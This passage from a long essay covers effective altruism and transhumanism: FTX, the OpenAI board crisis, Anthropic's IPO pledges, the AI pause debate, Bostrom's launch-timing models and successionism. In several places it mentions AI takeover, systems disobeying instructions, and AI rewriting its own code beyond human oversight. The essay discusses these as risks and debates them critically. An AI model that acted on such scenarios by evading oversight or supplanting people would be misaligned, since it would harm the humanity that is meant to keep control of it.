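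In early 2022 effective altruists expected to have far more money. Sam Bankman-Fried had met MacAskill for lunch in 2012, and *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) recounts how MacAskill persuaded him to earn to give. Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and became a billionaire. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, with MacAskill as an adviser, and had committed about $160 million by September. His companies also invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

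FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits to prop up his trading firm, and he later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and many of the people it had promised to support never got their money. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed both the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $27 million to FTX's creditors.

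People still disagree about whether the movement's ideas contributed to the fraud. Torres thinks they did, because earning to give encourages people to judge a job by the money it raises for charity. Bankman-Fried also took expected value further than most philosophers would. In a March 2022 interview the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a hypothetical bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, and to go on playing. Each round multiplies expected value by

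0.51 × 2 = 1.02

After 20 rounds, the expected value is about 1.5 times its starting value, but the world has only a 1 in 700,000 chance of still existing. Someone who runs a company this way will almost certainly ruin it. Still, risking your own money is very different from stealing other people's, and nothing in MacAskill's definition of effective altruism permits theft. The movement's leaders can more fairly be blamed for trusting one donor so much. In the 2024 survey, members were on average neutral about whether to ignore risk and maximise expected value.

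The fraud also damaged members' confidence in the movement. According to Longterm Wiki, a survey in the winter of 2023–24 found that satisfaction had declined. Members complained about a lack of leadership and, in some cases, too much emphasis on AI.

### The OpenAI board

Effective altruists also had some influence over OpenAI, whose board Karnofsky had joined with the 2017 grant. By the time he left the board in 2021, Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. In an online comment from around that time, Howie Lempel wrote that a number of effective altruists had followed them, but that OpenAI had since hired others who cared about alignment, such as Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined OpenAI's board.

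On 17 November 2023 Toner and three other directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. One of the three, Tasha McCauley, was also on the board of Effective Ventures in Britain. The other two, the scientist Ilya Sutskever and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, had no such role in effective altruism, and the board couldn't have removed Altman without their votes. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

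The directors attributed Altman's removal to a loss of trust, although many commentators called it an effective altruist coup against a company that was moving too fast. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the directors, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm's review for OpenAI also concluded that they had acted because trust had broken down, not out of concern about the safety of the company's products.

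Whatever the directors' motive, their legal power to dismiss the chief executive was of little use when the staff and the main investor were prepared to leave with him. Open Philanthropy had valued its seat on OpenAI's board because it expected the company to have great influence over the arrival of transformative AI. It was right about that influence, but by the end of 2023 nobody with close ties to effective altruism remained on the board. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had lost out to new products, and joined Anthropic. Fortune (2024) called Anthropic the main beneficiary of such departures.

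### 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving

The charity 80,000 Hours announced in early 2025 that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It thought AGI might arrive by 2030 and that too few people were preparing for it. Its older advice on other problems stayed online, but most of its new work would be about AI. This change went further than ranking AI first, because the charity had for years taught readers to compare causes and choose for themselves, and it was now mainly advising them on the cause it had chosen.

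Open Philanthropy had always worked mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna. That November it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and reorganised its programmes as funds that other donors could join. It kept funding causes other than AI. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected far more money for such work to come from elsewhere, much of it from AI companies. Pollard quotes its chief executive, Alexander Berger, who didn't expect Coefficient Giving to have "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

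### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic's links to effective altruism are old and mostly personal. As doctoral students, Anthropic founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan spent a drive to an event discussing which charities could do the most good. Moskovitz was an early investor, and Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, now works at the company. In *Effective Altruism’s big payday*, Stock (2026) reports that a former employee recalled an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He said yes, unsure whether the job depended on it.

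Anthropic's leaders don't describe themselves as effective altruists. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) calls Dario Amodei a key figure in the movement's early days but says he now denies any link to it. Torres considers Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects the movement to gain many billions of dollars when the company goes public.

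Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Its seven founders held about 240 million shares each and had pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price. On 18 November Anthropic sold shares to investors at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion and the founders' pledge at $112 billion.

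The table uses the closing price on 23 November, $87.64. The figures for employees are scaled down from a TechCrunch estimate cited by Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

| Source of money | Value | When and how firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | Not legally binding; most shares locked up for as long as a year |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Shares already in the fund; no timetable for grants |
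| Anthropic's match for employees' pledges | $49 billion | Depends on what employees pledge |
| Employees' pledged shares | $21 billion | Many can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027 |

Together this comes to about $262 billion, over 30 times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. Torres may still be wrong about where the money will go. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't chosen recipients, though one plans to give to a government savings scheme for American children. The company has promised $50 million for charities around San Francisco, with the first grants going to groups such as a food bank and a winter shelter. Effective altruists would not rank any of these causes near the top. But if only a tenth of the total reached the movement's causes, that would still be more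 than three times what Coefficient Giving has directed.

### Why worried people join AI companies

In November 2025, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model Claude should think and behave. His estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI had by then risen from 5% to double digits. In a post explaining the move, he was unusually frank about the case against it.

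Carlsmith thinks a leading AI company can do useful things that outsiders can't. If it tests its models for danger, others in the industry may copy it. Governments are more likely to believe evidence of danger from a company that loses money by publishing it, and a company that asks for regulation weakens the claim that regulation would destroy the industry. He thinks these benefits outweigh the harm Anthropic does by speeding up the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

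Karnofsky thinks many of Anthropic's competitors don't believe in the risks and would be delighted if Anthropic stopped, because they would have a better chance of winning and could recruit the people it lost. He also hopes Anthropic can develop safety measures cheap enough for those competitors to adopt.

Whether Anthropic makes catastrophe less likely depends on whether its safety work lowers the risk more than its part in the AI race raises it, and nobody has measured either effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk would be 20% without Anthropic. If its safety work subtracts two percentage points and its part in the race adds one, the risk falls to 19%, but if those figures are reversed, it rises to 21%. The company has done some of what Carlsmith hoped for, including giving $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. It has also raised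 a record $81.3 billion, much of which it can spend on building more powerful models.

Carlsmith doesn't think his choice depends entirely on this sum, because someone can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall if their work is useful enough and wouldn't otherwise get done. A more specific objection to his own work is that better instructions won't help much if the main danger is that AI systems will disobey them. He has some sympathy for this, but thinks instructions could also go wrong when a system follows them, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. They might also matter to other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

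Carlsmith largely accepts the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. If they work in one place, they may make the same mistakes, and fewer of them will be free to criticise the company. He and Anthropic agreed that he could write publicly without its approval about anything except his work there, provided he made clear that he was speaking for himself. He also wrote that if he could not do the public writing he wanted to do, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

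He used this freedom in the same post, writing that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or playing an important part in it, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everybody. He thinks that in a wiser world, nobody would let any company try to build superintelligence with our present knowledge. He would prefer a global agreement to stop until we know much more. He also thinks Anthropic may some day have to drop out of the race alone, but he isn't confident that it would.

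The events at OpenAI in 2023 give some reason to share that doubt. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but failed to change the company's course, and an employee has far less power than they did. Anthropic's founders take catastrophic risk more seriously than Altman's supporters seemed to, but they would have to stop when they had the most to lose by stopping.

### Conflicts of interest

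Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists are too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should take the lead instead. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru (2022) attacked the same relationship in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, accusing effective altruists of driving a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, makes a separate accusation about what utilitarians at AI companies want the future to contain.

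In Stock's version of the complaint, utilitarians find it especially easy to persuade themselves that what benefits them is for the general good. Giving the money away only partly answers this, because an effective altruist also cares about the money that goes to charity.

The founders' pledges cover about 1.34 billion shares, so each dollar off the share price costs charity $1.34 billion. If Anthropic stopped developing new models and its share price halved, the pledges would lose about $59 billion. At $4,000 a life, that money would buy enough bed nets to save nearly 15 million people, although the cheapest opportunities would run out long before anyone had spent it all. Cutting the chance that AI kills all eight billion of us by 0.2 percentage points would save 16 million in expectation. An effective altruist should therefore accept the loss if stopping reduced the risk by that much. But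 while anyone can look up the share price, the 0.2 points are a guess, and a person who would rather not stop can guess lower or agree with Karnofsky that stopping would make things worse.

Some people in and around the movement have taken steps against such temptations. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though he expected the refusal to cost his family most of its wealth. When commenters on Carlsmith's post discussed whether he should turn down equity, one said that a warning may be more credible from someone who loses money by giving it. Carlsmith said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares fall, but admitted that some risk of bias would remain.

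Outside checks on AI companies have a similar problem. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which donors with ties to effective altruism fund much of the research, and funders, researchers and company staff are often friends, housemates or partners. METR, whose staff assessed Anthropic's progress in 2026, has a founder and several researchers who came from leading AI companies, and it has hired from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these ties in good faith. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which supports the article's point that independent people are hard to find.

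Williams's charge will become harder to answer as the Anthropic money arrives. A group campaigning to halt AI development might have to ask for support from people whose donations would shrink if it succeeded. After FTX collapsed, effective altruists tried not to rely on any single funder. Relying on hundreds of Anthropic employees is safer than relying on Bankman-Fried, since they are unlikely to all be committing fraud. But they hold shares in the same company, so a fall in its share price would reduce all their donations.

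The Trump administration has attacked the movement for the opposite reason, accusing effective altruists of promoting AI "doom" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Both accusations can be partly true, because the movement includes people who want to stop AI companies and people who work for them.

### What the movement is for now

Many people who came to AI through effective altruism now just say they work on AI safety, for practical reasons. FTX's collapse damaged the movement's reputation, politicians are more willing to meet policy experts than moral reformers, and engineers can make AI systems safer without sharing the movement's other concerns, such as malaria. Some student groups have changed their names and dropped the broader discussion of how to do good.

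Other members worry that an organisation that avoids saying what it means by "AI safety" may end up doing whatever its new partners want, since the term can mean preventing human extinction but also preventing copyright infringement or faulty self-driving cars. People who seek influence in order to reduce a risk can also keep seeking influence without ever working on the risk. Comparing causes used to protect against this by making people explain why their project mattered more than saving a child's life or reducing the suffering of animals on factory farms.

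In 2025 MacAskill proposed that effective altruism take on the whole transition to a world with AGI. He called this a "third way" and rejected two ideas he kept hearing, that the movement had done its job and could fade away, and that it should return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. Besides AI safety, more members would work on problems such as AI-assisted coups, the welfare of AI systems, and who gets to control space. He suggested that about 15% of members should work mainly outside the movement's established causes for now, rising to 30% or more, and that the older causes should continue.

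MacAskill argues that these other problems are more neglected than AI safety. AI safety has its own institutions and training programmes, and he estimated that a starting job in technical research could pay around $1 million a year, including equity. People will now enter that field out of ordinary ambition, but almost nobody has a commercial reason to study how to prevent an AI-assisted coup. MacAskill admits a weakness in the plan, which is that these new fields have few organisations to employ anyone. And for someone who thinks AI will probably take over and kill everyone, most of the other problems hardly matter unless we solve that one.

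Members who want to keep global health and animal welfare at the centre can point out that these causes still have the evidence of success that first distinguished the movement. Some of them joined to fight poverty and think forecasts of AGI within a few years are badly overconfident. They also have more support than the movement's public image suggests. On average, respondents to the 2024 survey would have given about 37% of resources to near-term help for people, 24% to near-term help for animals and 35% to longtermist causes.

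The new wealth could make this argument less bitter, since there may be enough money for all three groups. Singer calls the wealth a once-in-a-lifetime chance to make an impact on extreme poverty, and Cameron Meyer Shorb of the Wild Animal Initiative expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. Careers are harder to divide among causes, because someone who works on AI for the next ten years can't also spend those years working on malaria.

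## 2022 to 2026: Whether to hurry or delay superintelligence

Anyone who thinks superintelligence could cure ageing, but could also kill everyone, has to decide how long we should wait for it. Delay is bad for transhumanists who hope for much longer lives, because about 62 million people die every year. Longtermists consider extinction a far greater loss, so they can accept a longer wait. But some transhumanists want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and some effective altruists want it developed sooner.

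### Effective accelerationism

In 2022 a few pseudonymous Twitter users started effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose name is a play on "effective altruism". They wanted companies to develop AI as fast as possible. In December 2023 Forbes identified the best known of them, "Beff Jezos", as the physicist Guillaume Verdon.

The founders of effective accelerationism start from thermodynamics. Living things survive by capturing energy and using it up, and intelligence and markets help them capture more. The founders concluded that the universe favours growth, and that we should help by moving humanity up the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use. This is a weak argument, because a wildfire also uses up energy very quickly and nobody has a duty to help it spread. The movement makes a stronger, practical case when it points out that technology has made people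 much richer and healthier, and that regulators have often obstructed it.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen became its most prominent ally. In June 2023 his firm, a16z, published an essay in which he compared campaigners for AI regulation to the supporters of Prohibition, who included Baptists who sincerely thought alcohol was harmful and bootleggers who made money from the ban. He expected large AI companies to use sincere people's fears to get rules that kept out competitors. He accepted that this didn't refute the fears, which needed a separate answer. That October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that preventing an AI that would have saved lives is a form of murder.

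Max More is more cautious than the accelerationists. In his proactionary principle, he favours the freedom to innovate but also asks people to weigh the possible harm. Some accelerationists would also be content for AI to replace humanity, which conflicts with the aims of transhumanists who want to live for a thousand years.

### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted companies to spend that time on safety rules that independent experts would check, and wanted governments to step in if the companies refused to pause. Reason (2023), which criticized the pause as a bad idea that wouldn't work anyway, listed among the signatories Elon Musk and Brian Atkins, who had founded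 the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky. The signatories weren't hostile to AI as such. In the text reproduced in *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, they hoped for "a long AI summer" in which society could enjoy the systems it already had.

By September more than 30,000 people had signed the letter, but no leading company had paused, and Musk had started a new AI company that year. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he hadn't expected it to stop the companies, and that they were in a "race to the bottom".

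Effective altruists debated a pause on their forum that autumn. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what "pause" meant and whether one would help. One worry in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* was that a pause would favor the least responsible developers. Another was that progress would partly catch up once a pause ended. Powerful AI would then arrive later, but researchers would have less time with the systems just before it, which are probably the most useful to study.

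### Transhumanists reply

More called the six-month moratorium "a terrible idea". Cannon (2023) summarises his reasons in *AI Apocalypse*. People have wrongly predicted disasters for centuries, so More wanted strong evidence for this one. He thought China and Russia would probably ignore a pause. Chips would keep improving during it, so AI might advance suddenly when it ended, and progress in medicine and life extension would slow in the meantime. He also expected many competing AIs with conflicting goals, which would make it hard for any one of them to take over.

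Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger and with More about the moratorium. He doubted that anyone could stop secret projects and thought the best protection was to spread power more widely.

David Wood, another transhumanist, thought More was offering a false choice between stopping and rushing. Someone who sees mountains beyond a swamp can look for a safe place to cross. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, also challenged More's arithmetic. More had quoted a list of eight conditions that must all hold before AI can destroy us, such as that it is uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. If each has a 50% chance, and they are independent, the chance of all eight is

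0.5^8 ≈ 0.4%

Wood replied that AI could cause a catastrophe in several different ways, for instance through a design flaw, a hacker or an unforeseen interaction with another AI. We should therefore add the probabilities instead of multiplying them. If there are four independent ways, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 18.5%

In a comment on Wood's post, More conceded that Wood's method made sense for the full range of dangers. He had been uneasy about multiplying, and now said it suited only the scenario in which a superintelligence turns on us. He also denied that he wanted to rush. He wanted courts to hold AI companies liable for harm and insurers to price the risk, and he opposed a central AI regulator because industries tend to capture their regulators.

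Liability works well when a company harms some people and others survive to sue. But Wood distinguishes harm from ruin, and liability can't address a ruin like extinction because nobody would be left to sue. More could still reply that the prospect of smaller lawsuits would make companies more careful. That is probably true, but companies would still have too little incentive to avoid the largest risk.

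### The call for a ban

Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter either. In TIME he wrote that six months would be better than nothing, but that the signatories were "asking for too little to solve it". He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs and, if necessary, to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

In their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide ban on developing more advanced AI. It would also cover the computing power behind such AI and research on better algorithms. The ban would have no fixed end, though they hope that researchers with enhanced intelligence could eventually make superintelligence safe.

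Yudkowsky, More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, all regulars on the Extropians' list in the 1990s, debated whether to hurry or delay superintelligence online in January 2026. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports More's argument that doing without AGI is also an existential risk, because ageing is killing everyone alive. He also feared that only an authoritarian world government could enforce a ban. Yudkowsky thought a treaty could work if the United States and China were prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Sandberg took treaties seriously, but pointed out that AI is getting smaller and more efficient, while a nuclear weapons programme needs large plants that inspectors can find. He hoped that several imperfect safeguards together might be enough.

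Yudkowsky thought they all wanted much the same thing. "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences," he said, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026). Readers can check how far that is true against a paper Bostrom published soon afterwards.

### Bostrom's risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for no gain. He thinks we are more like a patient with severe heart disease considering dangerous surgery, because we will all die anyway without superintelligence.

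His first model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Let *m* be the yearly death rate and *q* the quality of life, with 0 for life before superintelligence and 1 for life after a successful launch. If the death rate stays constant, people can expect to live another 1/*m* years. Launching therefore raises the quality-adjusted life expectancy of people now alive if the risk that it kills everyone is below

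1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. After success, he assumes 1,400 years, which is how long we would live on average if we kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. The table also includes a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years.

| Years left without it | Years left with it | Quality of life afterwards | Risk below which launching raises life expectancy |
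|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | Same | 97% |
| 40 | 1,400 | Doubled | 99% |
| 40 | 60 | Same | 33% |
| 40 | 60 | Doubled | 67% |

The 97% figure is arithmetically correct, since a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, slightly more than 40. But taking that gamble means accepting almost certain death this year for a small chance of a very long life, and hardly anyone would choose that. Bostrom says the figure describes only the effect on life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable. His later models account for most people's preference for their next ten years over ten extra years a millennium from now.

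### How long to wait

We might also launch later, after more safety research. Suppose research cuts the risk by the same percentage every year. With 40 years left on average, about one person in 40 dies during each year of waiting. Early on, a year of research may be worth this, but as the risk falls there is less of it left to remove. Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best launch date shows that we should launch once the risk has fallen to

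(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

Here *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*). The table applies the formula to Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
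| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |

In the column for a starting risk of 50%, an early launch is best when research reduces the risk either very slowly or very quickly, and the longest waits are at rates in between. If research reduces the risk by only 1% a year, the first year of waiting removes half a percentage point, which doesn't make up for the people who die in that year. If it reduces the risk by 90% a year, the danger is nearly gone within two years, so there is little reason to wait longer.

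Bostrom then discounts later years. The effect depends on how good life would be after a successful launch. These figures are for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year:

| Life after a successful launch | Wait with no discounting | Wait with a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 8.8 years | 15.3 years |
| Twice as good | 8.5 years | 5.7 years |

If superintelligence would lengthen life without improving it, its benefit is mostly extra centuries in the distant future, and people who discount the future value these much less. They then have less reason to risk the years they already have. But if it would also make life twice as good from the start, these impatient people lose more by waiting, so they want to launch earlier.

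The acceptable risk also depends on a person's age and health. Suppose a successful launch would give everyone 20 more years. Someone with five years left would gain from launching at any risk below 80%, but someone with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that a policy giving priority to the worst off would therefore move faster.

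### Reaching AGI quickly, then pausing

A constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the actual system and use its abilities to help with the work. Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, then a slowdown once researchers have solved the easy problems.

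An example with invented numbers shows why this favours a short pause. Suppose a new AGI carries a 20% risk. Three months of work halve that risk, the next year removes a third of what is left, and every later year removes 3%.

| Period of waiting | Risk removed | Chance that an average person dies meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 10 percentage points | 0.6% |
| Next 12 months | 3.3 percentage points | 2.5% |
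| 12 months after that | 0.2 percentage points | 2.5% |

The best time to launch would be after about 15 months. In some of Bostrom's scenarios, it is even worth hurrying through the years before AGI to reach the productive period sooner. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also models tests that give some information about how dangerous a system is. He assumes the tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best launch date then depends on the results, and developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

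The pause would come when it is hardest to keep. Bostrom would prefer the leading company to pause for as long as its lead lasts, since this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks the lead is now only a few months. Governments could hold everyone back for longer, though they might exempt their armed forces, push the work into secret programmes or never lift the ban. Each generation of officials might also have its own reasons to put the launch off. There is a real danger that companies will follow only the first half of "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because the first half suits their commercial interests and the second goes against them.

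### Whose future counts

Bostrom counts only people now alive, and says that his analysis doesn't imply support for any policy. He leaves the impersonal view for later work, which he has since said may never get done. The omission matters a great deal because he had argued in "Astronomical Waste" that cutting existential risk by one percentage point could be worth a delay of ten million years.

The table below extends his model. Every row starts with a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, and the last two assume that humanity's future could last a billion years.

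| What the decision-maker cares about | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| The life expectancy of people now alive | 32% | 9 years |
| The same, but willing to give up 10% of it for later generations | 16% | 22 years |
| The whole future, with a 0.1% yearly risk of some other extinction that superintelligence would end | 2% | 64 years |
| The whole future, with no other risk | 1 in 51 million | 333 years |

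So people who agree about every fact can disagree by centuries about when to launch superintelligence. Yudkowsky is right that predictions matter too. If the risk started at 5%, someone who counts only present people would launch at once, and if it started at 99%, they would wait 22 years. But after that wait they would launch with a 32% risk of killing everyone, which Yudkowsky would surely reject, so at least some of the disagreement is about values.

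The second row may be the most useful because it describes many ordinary people, who care mostly about those now alive but would give up something for later generations. In that row, a fairly small sacrifice halves the risk.

### Objections to the paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that we should hurry, and if anyone objects, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the other analysis for a future that may never come.

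The disclaimers are clear enough, and Bostrom has spent much of his career on the impersonal view. But he states the comparison with surgery as a fact about our situation, without adding that it depends on whom we count. Readers will remember the comparison better than the disclaimers, and those at AI companies have reasons to like it.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient agrees to surgery, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would be operating on eight billion people who hadn't agreed. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to support a launch. This is a strong objection to a company acting alone. But people who would die during a long ban haven't agreed to the ban either, so a vote should offer both options.

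Several other critics, writing on LessWrong, said that existing people care about more than how long and how well they live. They also want their children to do well and humanity to continue, so a calculation for existing people should include those wishes. One critic compared the person-affecting view to the outlook of a sociopath. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the view is the whole truth, but that it could be part of it and is worth working through separately. He had discussed concern for relatives, and thought that young people's concern for their parents roughly cancelled out old people's concern for their grandchildren. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but spending little on future generations doesn't mean being indifferent to whether they exist.

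Another critic proposed a deal that kills 97% of people for certain and gives the remaining 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. In the first model, this is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies. Almost everyone would find the deal monstrous, yet it is better than the gamble in one respect, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that actively killing people may be different from allowing technology to continue, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both points seem fair, but neither explains why we should prefer the gamble that could end the human race.

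Death is also the worst possible outcome in Bostrom's models. But someone who controlled a superintelligence might keep others in permanent servitude, using advanced medicine to keep them alive. If that is at all likely, the case for waiting is stronger than it appears from Bostrom's numbers.

### Living longer without superintelligence

Much of the urgency comes from the assumption that only superintelligence can defeat ageing soon. Wood (2026), in *Removing the pressure to rush*, suggests that despair about ageing makes people more willing to gamble on AI, and that good results from ordinary longevity research would make them more patient. He wants donors to fund experiments on middle-aged mice with about 12 months left to live. The aim is to at least double that remaining time by combining treatments that repair different kinds of damage. In a first trial, the effects of four treatments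 added up but fell short of the target, and the next trial will use eight.

Wood is executive director of the foundation running the experiments, so he has an interest in the conclusion. His link between ageing and recklessness is also only a hypothesis, and companies have many other reasons to race. But Bostrom's model supports part of it. Suppose we learned that a treatment would cut age-related deaths by 90% from five years from now. Waiting 50 years would then cost about as many of these deaths as waiting

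5 + (45 × 0.1) = 9.5 years

does today. A treatment like that would make a long delay far less costly.

### Is the case for delay utilitarian?

Matthew Barnett considers himself an effective altruist but wants AI to go faster. In an essay on the movement's forum, he argued that effective altruists' usual case for delay isn't really utilitarian. They often treat an AI takeover like an asteroid strike that would destroy the whole future, but he argued that AIs that killed us could go on to build a vast civilisation. To a utilitarian, most of the future's value might survive if those AIs had good lives. Barnett concluded that many effective altruists give special weight to the human species without saying so.

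He still thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people it killed. But if we are mainly concerned with them, he argues, we must also count those who would die while waiting for AI-assisted medicine. In his example, a ten-year pause halves a 2% risk of extinction, which would save about 82 million people in expectation. But if about 68 million people a year would have lived without the pause, it would lead to 680 million deaths.

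This overstates how many deaths a delay would cause, because even a superintelligence couldn't end all deaths on its first day. An effective altruist who debated him accepted that if future people don't count, a pause would have to reduce the risk by about one percentage point a year to be worthwhile. But he expected a pause to reduce it by more than that, so their disagreement on this point is about predictions.

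Barnett's main argument defeats the utilitarian case for delay only if a civilisation of AIs would be, on average, at least as valuable as ours. If it were 99% as valuable, a takeover would destroy 1% of the future's value, and on Bostrom's old figures, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point would still justify a delay of about 100,000 years.

Barnett thinks we know too little to assume that a future under AI would be worse than one under our descendants. His critics answered that our descendants will probably value much of what we value because they will share our genes and culture, while an AI that had killed everyone might not share our values or be conscious. Barnett acknowledges that a utilitarian could argue for delay on these grounds, but says effective altruists have rarely made that argument in detail. That makes his challenge useful, though it seems odd not to treat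 an AI's killing everyone as evidence about its values.

### A pause that others could check

Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested a way to monitor and enforce an optional pause or slowdown in AI development, because it feared AI might start to rewrite its own code beyond human oversight.

Monitoring matters most in a close race, where neither side can safely stop on trust alone. Bostrom thought that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. He also considered a rule that would allow AGI once it met safety standards. This might be better than a ban in theory, but he expected the standards to be hard to define precisely enough.

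## 2023 to 2026: Whether AI should replace humanity

Some people who work on AI go further than Matthew Barnett and would accept the end of humanity if better minds replaced it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, named this view successionism.

Few people say AI should replace humanity. But in 2026 journalists, politicians and company executives argued about the idea a lot, and they often confused it with milder views.

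### Four positions

| Position | Who has the final say | What happens to people | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | People | They live on much as they are | Some in both movements, and many outside them |
| Enhancement or merger | Enhanced people | They live on, greatly changed | Mostly transhumanists |
| Handover | AI | They live on under its authority | Many effective altruists in AI safety, some transhumanists |
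| Replacement | AI | They die out | A few transhumanists, a few utilitarians, and some AI researchers in neither movement |

People who want AI to remain a tool expect it to do more and more of the work while humans choose its aims. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman defend this position in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), and want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Plenty of transhumanists and effective altruists would be content with this arrangement if it could last, but many of them doubt, as Vinge did, that people can keep control of something much cleverer than themselves.

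Most transhumanists would rather become more capable beings than be served or succeeded by them. In a 2025 interview, the investor Peter Thiel hesitated for a long time over whether the human race should survive, then said yes. He went on to say that he wanted technology to transform people radically and make them immortal, as Torres (2025) recounts in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects that the word "successionism" lets people like Thiel escape criticism too easily, because they reject replacement by AI but still want posthumans to take over from our species, and expect to be among them. This warning is fair about anyone who would push the unenhanced aside, but less fair to transhumanists who want enhancement to be a free choice, since people who declined it could carry on as they are.

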